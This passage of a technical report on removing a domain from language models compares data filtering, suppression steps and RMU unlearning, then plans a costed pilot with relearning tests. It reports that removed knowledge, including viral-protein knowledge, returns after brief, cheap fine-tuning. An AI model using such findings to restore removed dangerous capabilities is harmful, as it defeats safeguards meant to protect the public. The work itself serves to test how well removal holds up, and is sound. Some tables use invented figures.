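The first term pushes the model towards uniform guessing on 40,000 samples of its own output, which represent everything it knows. The main experiments treated medicine as the subject to keep, whereas this report usually uses it as the example of a subject to remove. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four medical tests fell only from 50.6 to 47.5 per cent, while the share of disguised harmful requests it answered fell from about 29 to 0.3 per cent.

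The collateral loss was severe, as the same model's general scores show:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 76% | 48% |
| Choosing the likely next sentence | 60% | 35% |
| MMLU | 44% | 23% |
| School mathematics problems | 71% | 0.4% |

The forgetting was also shallow, since further training on 400 ordinary instruction examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to about 40 per cent. Continuing to pretrain such a model, even on harmless text, would probably restore some of the lost knowledge.

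In the same experiments, training on the medical text alone, without the forgetting term, raised the share of disguised harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model answered from 29 to 46 per cent. Narrow training on permitted text can therefore make unwanted answers more common. However, this fine-tuning was brief and probably weakened the model's trained refusals, so the result is weak evidence about a long filtered run.

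### Choosing between these methods and a schedule alone

| Method | Examples of the removed domain | Teacher | Extra compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, noise and distillation | About 0.01% of the pretraining data | A suppressed copy | 20–35% of the pretraining corpus at α = 0.6 | Models up to 2 billion parameters |
| Suppression steps | 5% of the corpus | None | About 2%, plus a third to a half more memory | Models up to 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
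| Surrogate, penalty and replay | None from the original data | None, but a record of the old weights | Generating samples and computing Fᵢ | Image generators |
| Forgetting all but one domain | None | None | 10,000 steps, with sampling | Models up to 7 billion parameters |

A developer who has filtered a corpus can take examples for suppression from the removed documents, but should not use all of them. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to catch 99 per cent of medical documents, and fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. For the suppression set they used a much stricter threshold, which missed about half of the medical documents but made 94 per cent of the selected documents medical. Wrongly filtering out a biology article removes only that article from the training data, but including it in the suppression set trains the model to be worse at biology.

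A schedule alone is preferable when the developer has to continue training anyway and can accept little collateral loss, especially in subjects close to the removed one, or when there is too little text to repair a shrunken model. If the filtered run stalls well short of the reference model, suppression steps are the natural addition, because a pilot needs only about 2 per cent more compute. Shrinking becomes worthwhile when retraining still brings the knowledge back quickly and the developer can do a repair run of several hundred billion tokens.

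## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or comes back quickly

A high medical loss doesn't show how much training would bring the knowledge back, which matters to a developer who releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. Marosi and Antal used gradient ascent to make chess models bad at answering a check, then resumed training with every reply to check left out of the loss. Their score was the probability the models gave to legal replies, divided by the total probability they gave to legal replies and king-endangering moves. Within 12 steps of training on this permitted data alone, the score had climbed back to between 81 and 91 per cent. The scores of models that had never trained on replies to check moved by less than 3 points.

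### The relearning test

A relearning test measures how much text from the removed domain a model must be retrained on to regain its ability in that domain. The developer runs the test on the filtered model, the reference model and the checkpoint from before the filtered run.

1. **Collect the data.** The retraining text should cover the whole domain and overlap with neither the training data nor the final test. Coverage matters because relearning can be narrow. When Marosi and Antal taught a chess model 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, the probability it gave to legal moves in other knight checks rose from 57 to 90 per cent. In positions where the only legal reply was to block the check, it fell from 39 to 35 per cent.
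2. **Set the target level.** The untouched checkpoint's medical loss is a natural choice. That checkpoint needs the same retraining too, because the new text will probably improve it as well.
3. **Sweep the learning rate for each model separately** and keep the rate that reaches the target in the fewest steps.
4. **Set the budget.** Retraining continues until the reference model reaches the target, with frequent measurements in the first few dozen steps. A run that stops earlier gives only a lower bound. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* shows how much can depend on the budget: one later paper describes it as having resisted 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, and another as having recovered within 305 million.

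The result is a ratio:

relearning ratio = tokens the filtered model needs / tokens the reference model needs

If the reference model needs 2 million tokens of medical text and the filtered model needs 400,000, the ratio is 0.2, so the filtered model relearns medicine five times as fast as a model that never knew it. A ratio near 1 would mean that the filtered model's earlier medical training no longer helps.

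Part of this advantage may come from a head start, since a filtered model usually begins with a lower medical loss than the reference. Marosi and Antal corrected for this by starting the count for the never-taught model at the point where it matched the other model's starting score. Reporting the ratio with and without this correction separates what the model can still do from what it can quickly recover.

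### What a model learns about a skill it was never taught

Even the reference model may learn the domain quickly, because the rest of the corpus teaches some of it. Marosi and Antal measured this with target thinning, which leaves all the text in place as input but removes some or all of a skill's tokens from the training loss. In chess, the skill was replying to check, which comes up in about 7 per cent of positions. Dropping whole games that contain a check delayed learning of the skill by 78 to 87 per cent as much as thinning to the same density did.

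They call the contribution of everything else corpus support, written τ. It expresses what the rest of the corpus teaches in units of what the skill's own examples teach. To calculate it, they compare a never-taught and a fully taught model with the same background loss:

τ / (1 + τ) = odds of a legal reply, never taught / odds of a legal reply, fully taught

Corpus support fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. Both models improved, but the fully taught one improved much faster.

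Much of this support came from closely related material. Also removing the training signal for positions where a careless move would expose the king cut corpus support by 63 per cent, compared with 19 or 33 per cent for removing random groups of positions. If the removed domain were medicine, biology and chemistry would presumably provide most of the support.

### What it costs to acquire the skill later

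Filtering therefore leaves a wider gap as models improve, but becomes easier to undo. Marosi and Antal put the missing replies back into the loss at several points in training and counted the tokens each model needed before it gave 60 per cent of its probability to legal moves when in check. They divided this by the number of tokens a model of the same size needs when trained from random weights.

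| Parameters | Background loss when the replies returned | Tokens needed, as a share of training from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 2.21 | 24% |
| 9.7 million | 2.04 | 10.6% |
| 9.7 million | 1.83 | 0.8% |
| 64 million | 2.21 | 10.9% |
| 64 million | 1.88 | 0.9% |
| 64 million | 1.62 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the model needed about two optimizer steps. Across all the chess runs, the training needed from the best checkpoint was between 0.10 and 0.78 per cent. These figures leave out 50 steps, run without any of the missing replies, that restored the optimizer's running averages and warmed up the learning rate. Including them raises the range to between 3.1 and 7.5 per cent.

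A good model might learn anything quickly, so they also taught the models a false rule of equal difficulty, made by scrambling the move labels. Models starting from random weights needed the same number of tokens to learn either rule, to within 6 per cent, but models starting from trained checkpoints needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the true one. Most of the reduction in tokens was therefore specific to the real skill.

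Web text gave similar results. Models with 7 billion parameters were trained without the loss on tokens that state a country's capital, and the loss on those tokens was restored at six points in training. From the last checkpoint, two models needed 1.8 and 1.1 per cent of the tokens that training from random weights takes to reach the target. From the checkpoint before it, they needed 11 and 12 per cent. From the three earliest checkpoints, neither model reached the target within about 590 million tokens.

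The best predictor of how much retraining a model needed was how far a fully taught model with the same background loss exceeded the target level. Marosi and Antal measured this surplus in logits, the logarithm of the odds. Each extra logit cut the retraining needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in a model of chemical formulas. The model's own score on the skill was a nearly useless predictor. Among 207 runs that started with scores near the floor, the surplus correctly ranked 85 per cent of pairs by the retraining they needed, while the score ranked 53 per cent correctly, barely better than chance. Two filtered models with the same poor medical score may therefore need very different amounts of retraining.

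### Rust at 7 billion parameters

The programming-language experiment comes closest to a real domain. Marosi and Antal trained a model on filtered text for 15,000 steps, then switched it to unfiltered text and compared it with a model trained on unfiltered text throughout. The filtered model closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens, about 2 per cent of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. It closed three-quarters of the gap after 40 million tokens and nine-tenths after 341 million.

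Its ability to write working code returned later. The table shows the share of its attempts at small Rust functions that compiled.

| Tokens of unfiltered text | Filtered model | Never-filtered model, continued on the same text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 44.7% |
| 63 million | 16.8% | not given |
| 126 million | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| 252 million | 28.5% | not given |
| 500 million | 37.4% | 41.1% |

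The compile rate barely moved over the first 126 million tokens, although by then the model had closed more than three-quarters of the gap in predicting terms. The developer should track both loss and compile rate in a relearning test, because loss alone would have shown recovery early, while compile rate alone would have suggested resistance for much longer.

Rust makes up 0.22 per cent of the unfiltered stream, so 500 million tokens contain only about 1.1 million tokens of Rust. The filter had also let through about 259,000 tokens of Rust before the test began. If those count, the model needed 28 per cent of the usual Rust tokens to close half the gap, rather than 2 per cent. But smaller models whose filters removed every labelled document also recovered quickly. Of 12 such models, each trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese documents, 11 closed half the gap with 1.9 to 7.5 per cent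 of the domain tokens that training from random weights takes.

### Why a model that once knew the domain should recover faster

The models discussed so far had little or no earlier training on the missing skill, whereas a filtered run from a finished checkpoint starts with a model that has had a great deal. Such a model will probably recover the skill at least as fast, which would make filtering from the start the best case for resisting relearning.

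Marosi and Antal tested part of this inference. They continued training fully taught chess models for 8 million or 64 million tokens with replies to check excluded from the loss, which is a small version of continued pretraining on filtered data. They also unlearned the skill in other copies. When starting scores were matched, never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target as models that had once had the skill.

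For chemical formulas, the skill was closing a ring with the right digit. Continued training without those digits in the loss cut the models' score from about 0.9 to between 0.01 and 0.04. But these models had not completely forgotten the skill. Models that had never been taught it needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn it as these models needed to relearn it. The score probably fell because those digits were never the correct answer at the positions still in the loss, so training lowered their probability everywhere. Filtering out medical text could similarly lower the probability of drug names without removing the underlying knowledge.

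The advantage was smaller in web text. For matching verbs to subjects in models of 300 million parameters, never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as previously taught ones. But neither kind of removal had brought the skill down to the never-taught level. These are narrow skills in models of at most 300 million parameters, and the withdrawal runs lasted only about 500 steps at the batch size of the relearning runs. A filtered run of 100,000 steps on a whole domain could leave less knowledge behind, but nobody appears to have measured that.

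Models with better general ability should also need less retraining to recover a removed domain, if the relation between surplus and retraining holds for whole domains. A developer who improves the model on retained text while it forgets medicine may therefore be making medicine easier to reteach. Leakage also reduces the retraining needed. Chess models that had kept 3 per cent of the replies to check needed a quarter as much retraining as models that had kept none.

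Training only one upper layer, or only low-rank adapters (small added matrices that leave the original weights unchanged), was enough to recover the skill, though it took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training every weight. In 64-million-parameter models, adding the weight change from one relearning run to later checkpoints of the same run restored the skill without further training. If this carries over to language models, someone who retrains one released checkpoint on the domain could transfer the result to later ones.

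### Fine-tuning tests on filtered models

Rathi and Radford tested relearning by fine-tuning each of their medical models on PubMed articles, using the learning rate that brought it level with the unfiltered model in the fewest steps. They also tested RMU, the unlearning method that had produced the highest medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed fewer tokens to catch up than any filtered model. Compared with RMU, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens, and the model trained with medical tokens left out of the loss needed 3 times as many. When a placeholder replaced those tokens, so that they were never in the model's input, it needed 13 times as many.

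The model with the highest starting loss was thus the easiest to restore. With every method, larger models also needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, and that share fell fastest with RMU. Marosi and Antal report that even the filtered models recovered with less than 0.2 per cent of their pretraining tokens.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* applies the same test to models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. The largest had 3 billion parameters. After pretraining on about 315 billion tokens without viral proteins, the models trained on the excluded viral sequences for 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. Prediction of viral sequences recovered at every model size. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), or at most 80 dollars of computing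 time. Recovery also raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million parameters.

In the protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, the opposite of the trend in medicine. Some of the difference comes from the experimental designs. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining tokens, which shrinks the share, while the protein models all had the same token budget. Larger protein models also had a bigger gap to close, because the unfiltered model of the same size was better. The growth is uncertain at the top of the range. A 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as a 650-million-parameter model, so the published intervals imply that it needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens as the smaller model. Each protein model was also trained only once.

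Recovery varied widely between groups of viruses, which can't be seen in the averages. At 650 million parameters, the models took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs to recover on viral pathogens of concern and 4.1 to 4.6 on bacterial and unclassified viruses. A developer worried about one dangerous part of a domain should measure that part separately, because knowledge of it may return first.

### An audit of plain training on retained data

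Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested whether an outsider could still detect the removed examples in an unlearned model. In each run, they trained a network on the retained data plus a random half of a pool of examples, applied an unlearning method to that half, and guessed from the resulting network which examples had been in the half. They used the number of correct guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε. Any outcome can be at most e^ε times as likely with the unlearned model as with one retrained without the data, so if ε is zero, nobody can tell the two models apart.

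Plain fine-tuning on the retained data did badly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the lower bound was 81.5 when the removed images were a random sample and 84 when they came mostly from separate classes. On a small model trained on Shakespeare's text, it was 16. The figures for the two datasets are not comparable, because the largest bound the audit can reach depends on how many guesses it makes. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had lower bounds close to zero. One of these methods returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains on the retained data from there, but its networks reached only about 4 per cent accuracy.

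Plain fine-tuning lasted 50 passes through the data and used the same learning rate schedule as the original training. On CIFAR-100, this was either a cosine schedule or a one-cycle schedule. The one-cycle schedule raises the rate to a peak and lowers it once, much like rewarming. So returning to a high rate and then annealing did not remove the traces, but the experiment compared methods, and a higher peak might have weakened them.

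This audit is stricter than a developer needs when removing a domain, because a model could be useless at medicine and still carry faint evidence that it had read a particular article. The networks were also tiny, with about 825,000 parameters for the Shakespeare model, and the audit doesn't measure how quickly an ability returns.

### How the schedule can mislead the test

The learning rate of the relearning run is the easiest setting to get wrong. If it is too low, any model looks resistant. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, recovery took 1.4 to 2 times as many steps when the rate was cut to a third. Training from random weights also took about 1.5 times as many steps, so the ratio between the two changed little. Using one rate for all models is less reliable when their weights differ in size, as they will after a long run with strong weight decay, because the best rate for the reference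 may be too low or too high for the filtered model. Batch size also affects the step count. With batches a quarter of the size, recovery took 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens, so tokens are the better unit.

Testing an unannealed model can make relearning look faster or slower than it is, because part of the model's extra loss on medical text is noise from the high learning rate, which the final decay would remove. Relearning at a low rate removes this noise whatever the training text, so the model seems to relearn medicine faster than it does. Relearning at a high rate throughout keeps the noise, so the model may never reach a target loss set by an annealed checkpoint. The developer should therefore anneal every model before the test and again before the final measurement. A parallel run on retained text shows how much of the recovery needs no medical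 data.

The third mistake is to read general damage as successful forgetting. A very high peak learning rate can leave a model that learns everything slowly, including medicine. Higher general loss alone could slow learning this way. In the table of chess costs, the 64-million-parameter model's cost rose about twelvefold as background loss went from 1.88 to 2.21 nats, so a rise of 0.1 nats would roughly double it. The developer can check for general damage by teaching every model an unrelated subject that none of them has seen, as Marosi and Antal did with the scrambled chess rule. The numbers below are invented.

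| Model | Tokens to relearn medicine | Tokens to learn an invented subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Filtered, peak equal to pretraining | 0.4 million | 1.0 million |
| Filtered, peak four times as high | 1.2 million | 3.0 million |

The higher peak damages the model without increasing its resistance to relearning. It raises the relearning ratio from 0.2 to 0.6, but the model also takes three times as long to learn the invented subject. Dividing 0.6 by 3 to correct for this gives 0.2 again.

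## Planning a pilot and adding up its cost

A pilot should show whether a filtered run works before a team pays for a long one. Medicine is a suitable domain because it is harmless and two research groups have already built filters for it. The plan below is for a small team that rents a few GPUs and starts from a public checkpoint.

### The model, the text and the filter

The team needs the pretraining text as well as the weights, but most developers release only the weights. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases. All 14 fully open releases provided training code and data that others could reproduce, while none of the 27 that mainly offered weights provided either.

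Several fully open model families include checkpoints from throughout pretraining. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer family that also includes them, with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. A first pilot can use a smaller model.

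*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) is the best fit for the pilot. It releases the weights, intermediate checkpoints, logs and code for models of 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, all trained with one documented recipe. The pilot uses the versions trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In these runs, the learning rate rises for 25,000 steps, stays constant, then falls linearly over the last 20 per cent of training. The last checkpoint before that fall, at about 240 billion tokens, is still at the full learning rate. FineWeb-Edu holds 1.4 trillion tokens, so plenty of unseen text of the same kind remains and the team needs no separate replay.

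Rathi and Radford also used FineWeb-Edu, because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. Glarou and Jaggi published code for a document filter on the same collection. A language model labelled 50,000 documents, and a simple classifier learned from those labels to rank the rest. The pilot removes the top 20 per cent of tokens, as they did. For a rarer domain, a word list can clear most documents before any closer check, as it did for 91.58 per cent of them in *Deep Ignorance*.

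A document filter still leaves some medical text behind. Rathi and Radford found that 23 per cent of documents contain no medical tokens and 37 per cent are more than 10 per cent medical. The other 40 per cent contain a smaller share, and most of them would pass the filter. If the pilot is sensitive to leakage, the next step is to leave those scattered tokens out of the loss.

### The runs

Every continued run starts from the 240-billion-token checkpoint of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each run moves to its new learning rate over 300 steps, holds that rate, then lowers it to zero over the last 6 billion tokens. The new rates are multiples of the checkpoint's peak learning rate.

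| Run | Text | Rate | Tokens | Steps | Final decay | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Unfiltered | Old peak, falling at once | 6 billion | 6,000 | Whole run | All |
| Low, filtered | Filtered | Half | 30 billion | 30,000 | Last 6,000 steps | All |
| Low, control | Unfiltered | Half | 30 billion | 30,000 | Last 6,000 steps | All |
| Middle, filtered | Filtered | Same | 30 billion | 30,000 | Last 6,000 steps | All |
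| Middle, control | Unfiltered | Same | 30 billion | 30,000 | Last 6,000 steps | All |
| High, filtered | Filtered | Double | 30 billion | 30,000 | Last 6,000 steps | All |
| High, control | Unfiltered | Double | 30 billion | 30,000 | Last 6,000 steps | All |
| Leakage | Filtered, with some medicine put back | Same | 30 billion | 30,000 | Last 6,000 steps | Losses only |
| Reference | Filtered, from random weights | Original recipe | 270 billion | 67,500 | Last 13,500 steps | All |

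The continued runs use batches of 1 million tokens. Nezhurina and colleagues used about 4 million, but that would give the continued runs only 7,500 steps, and forgetting seems to depend more on steps than on tokens. Smaller batches make the gradients noisier. A common rule of thumb for AdamW is to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Since these batches are about a quarter of the size, half the old peak may be the closest match to the original training.

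The leakage run restores 5 per cent of the medical text. Glarou and Jaggi's classifier figures imply that about 9 per cent of FineWeb-Edu is medical, so this adds about 140 million medical tokens. The filter already misses about 1 per cent of medical documents, so the deliberate leak makes the total amount of medical text in the run about six times as large.

"All" evaluations means three things:

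- **Losses** on medical, biology and general text at 300, 2,400 and 24,000 steps and after the decay.
- **Benchmarks** after the decay. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 26 per cent on MMLU and 21 per cent on CommonSenseQA, close to guessing on both, so neither can reveal damage. Its average on the other nine tests that Nezhurina and colleagues used is 64 per cent. For medical exams, the team should measure the loss on the text of the correct answer instead of accuracy, as Glarou and Jaggi did.
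- **The relearning test** after the decay. It takes a few million tokens per model, which is negligible here.

### What the plan costs

Nezhurina and colleagues estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this comes to about 10 billion operations per token and 3.06 × 10²¹ operations for the original pretraining. The protein experiments described earlier cost at most 80 dollars for 24 exaFLOPs, and at that price the original pretraining would cost about 10,000 dollars.

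| Part of the plan | Tokens | Share of the original pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Six runs at three rates | 180 billion | 60% |
| Leakage run | 30 billion | 10% |
| Starting value | 6 billion | 2% |
| Reference model | 270 billion | 90% |
| Total | 486 billion | 162% |

The pilot would use more compute than the retraining it was meant to avoid. The three-rate sweep alone uses 60 per cent of the pretraining compute and doesn't yet produce a model anyone would release. Running the document classifier adds 2 or 3 per cent to each filtered run.

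These proportions depend on how long pretraining lasted. Nezhurina and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and the same sweep would equal 18 per cent of that run.

### Cutting the cost

Some comparisons can stop early. Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between replay shares appear early in training, and the same should hold for leakage. Two leakage runs of 6 billion tokens each, at 1 and 5 per cent of the original medical density, can therefore replace the full-length leakage run. The team compares them with the middle filtered run at the same step. All three runs use the same learning rate, so the noise it causes largely cancels in the comparison.

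Pilot runs that compare peak learning rates need to be complete, because part of the extra loss at a high rate disappears during the final decay. Stopping earlier would favour the highest rate, whether or not it causes more lasting forgetting.

The team can save more by running the sweep on the 0.4-billion-parameter model, which takes about a quarter of the compute per token. Nezhurina and colleagues used the same recipe at all four sizes, so multiples of the old peak learning rate are comparable across sizes. Repeating the middle pair to measure chance variation uses part of the saving.

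| Stage | Model | Tokens | Share of the 1.7-billion model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting value and the middle pair | 0.4 billion | 66 billion | 5% |
| 2. Other two rates, repeat pair, two short leakage runs | 0.4 billion | 192 billion | 15% |
| 3. Reference model | 0.4 billion | 270 billion | 21% |
| 4. Starting value and the best pair | 1.7 billion | 66 billion | 22% |
| Total | | 528 billion at 0.4 billion, 66 billion at 1.7 billion | 63% |

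The order of the stages also matters. If the first pair shows no difference on medical text, the team will have spent about 500 dollars, and the later stages will be hard to justify without changing the method.

A small model can overstate how much the full-size model will forget, since larger models usually forget less. The 0.4-billion-parameter model was also trained on 750 tokens per parameter, compared with 176 for the larger one, which probably leaves it less spare capacity. The small model's reference may also understate the target, since the gap that filtering creates grows with model size. Stage 4 tests forgetting at full size but leaves the full-size target uncertain.

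### A decision rule

The team should fix its limits before the first run. The ones below are invented, and a team with different priorities should change them. A setting passes if, after the final decay:

1. **It forgets enough medicine for the general damage.** The filtered run's medical loss minus its control's must be at least 5 times the rise in general loss from the starting value.
2. **It spares the neighbour.** The same difference for biology must be no more than a third of the medical one.
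3. **Benchmarks hold.** The average on the nine tests may fall by at most 1 percentage point.
4. **It can finish.** The projected tokens needed to close half the gap to the reference must not exceed 150 billion, half of the original pretraining.

The ratio in the first condition is unreliable when general loss barely changes. In Glarou and Jaggi's 1-billion-parameter models, training from scratch on filtered data lowered general loss by 0.02 nats, which would make the ratio negative. Any fall in general loss, or any rise below 0.01 nats, should therefore count as a rise of 0.01 nats.

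The fourth condition relies on forgetting growing by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in steps. Suppose the reference's medical loss is 0.40 nats above the control's. At the old peak, the filtered run is 0.10 nats above its control after 2,400 steps and 0.20 after 24,000. The final decay reduces that 0.20 to 0.16, leaving four-fifths of the difference. To finish at 0.20, which is half the reference's gap, the run has to reach 0.25 before the decay. At 0.10 nats per tenfold increase, this takes about 3.2 times as many steps, or 76,000. With a decay over the last fifth of the run, the total is about 95 billion tokens.

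At double the peak, the difference is 0.20 nats after 2,400 steps and 0.30 after 24,000, but only 0.18 survives the decay. Here are both cases, again with invented numbers:

| Measure after the decay | Limit | Old peak | Double the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical loss above the control | none | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Rise in general loss | none | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Ratio of the two | at least 5 | 8 | 2 |
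| Biology loss above the control | a third of the medical figure | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Fall in benchmark average | at most 1 point | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Tokens to close half the gap | at most 150 billion | 95 billion | 65 billion |

The model trained with the old peak learning rate passes. The model trained with the higher peak forgets slightly more medicine and would reach the target sooner, but it fails the first three conditions. Before starting the longer run, the team should give the model that passed the relearning test. If the result is acceptable, the team can resume training from the copy saved at 24,000 steps, before the decay, which will take about 71 billion more tokens.

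If no setting passes, the pilot ends. Adding a fourth peak rate after seeing the results would mostly add another chance of passing by luck.

### How failures show in the curves

| Failure | What the curves look like | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| General collapse | General loss keeps rising after the first few hundred steps, in the filtered run and its control alike | A lower peak |
| No movement | Medical loss stays level with the control's at 2,400 and 24,000 steps | A check of the filter, then more steps or suppression |
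| Forgetting that vanishes on annealing | Medical loss is well above the control's at a constant rate, but the difference nearly closes during the decay | A longer constant phase rather than a higher peak |
| Loss of the neighbouring domain | Biology loss rises in the filtered run but not in the control, while general loss stays flat | A filter that removes fewer biology documents |
| Leakage | The medical difference grows at first, then levels off early, and it levels off lower in the runs with added medicine | A stricter filter, or masking of medical tokens |

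A large leak of medical text through the filter can keep medical loss almost exactly where it started, so leakage can look like no movement. The two short leakage runs help tell the two apart. If adding medical text noticeably lowers medical loss, the text the filter missed probably matters too. If it makes no difference, either leakage is harmless or the filter was already letting through so much medical text that a little more has no effect. Searching a few hundred retained documents by hand should show which.

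The filter may raise biology loss even when the schedule is sound, as it did when Glarou and Jaggi filtered from the start of training. The rise should be smaller for a finished checkpoint, which has already learned biology, but a team that sees one should examine the removed documents before blaming the learning rate.

### Three ways to spend the same compute

Suppose the team has the compute for 60 billion tokens at 1.7 billion parameters, a fifth of the original pretraining.

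| Option | What the budget buys | Effect on medicine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on filtered text | 60 billion tokens from the open checkpoint, with no control | Unmeasured for a single domain | The result may fall far short of the reference |
| Retrain from scratch on filtered text | The same size on 60 billion tokens, or 0.4 billion parameters on 255 billion | Large, and the gap grows with model size | A weaker general model |
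| Unlearn directly with RMU | About 8 million tokens, so nearly all the budget is left over | Very high loss that retraining quickly reverses | Damage to biology |

At 20 tokens per parameter, retraining a filtered model of 1.8 billion parameters takes about 36 billion tokens. That is an eighth of the compute used to train the open 1.7-billion-parameter checkpoint, which saw 176 tokens per parameter, and less than a quarter of the compute for the six-run sweep at full size. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, trained at about this ratio, and Rathi and Radford used eight H200 GPUs.

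Retraining lowers general ability. When Nezhurina and colleagues increased the training of the 1.7-billion-parameter FineWeb-Edu model from 300 billion tokens to 1 trillion, its average over all eleven tests rose from about 57 to 60 per cent. At the same rate, cutting training from 300 billion tokens to 60 billion would lower the average by 4 to 5 points. The true loss is probably larger, because gains shrink as training lengthens. The team can check this for free by looking up the released model's scores at an early checkpoint.

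RMU takes almost no compute, since Rathi and Radford needed only 1,000 small steps. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to their filtered 1-billion-parameter model. Filtering and RMU together raised the loss on medical questions by 4.69 nats over an unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone, and the loss on biology questions by 1.13 nats, compared with 0.44. Restoring the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed then took 150,000 tokens, only 1.5 times as many as for filtering alone. Filtering individual tokens from the start took 230,000 tokens to undo and did slightly less damage to biology.

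For a model this small, retraining on filtered text is the safer use of the budget if anyone outside the team will be able to fine-tune the weights. If users can reach the model only through an interface, RMU may be enough, and the team can spend the rest on testing how easily users get around it. Continued training makes most sense when the team was going to update the model anyway, since the only additions are the filter, the controls and the reference. It also becomes more attractive as pretraining gets longer. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, the full 486-billion-token plan would take about 5 per cent of the original compute, while retraining on a fifth of the tokens would take 20 per cent, or 2 trillion tokens.
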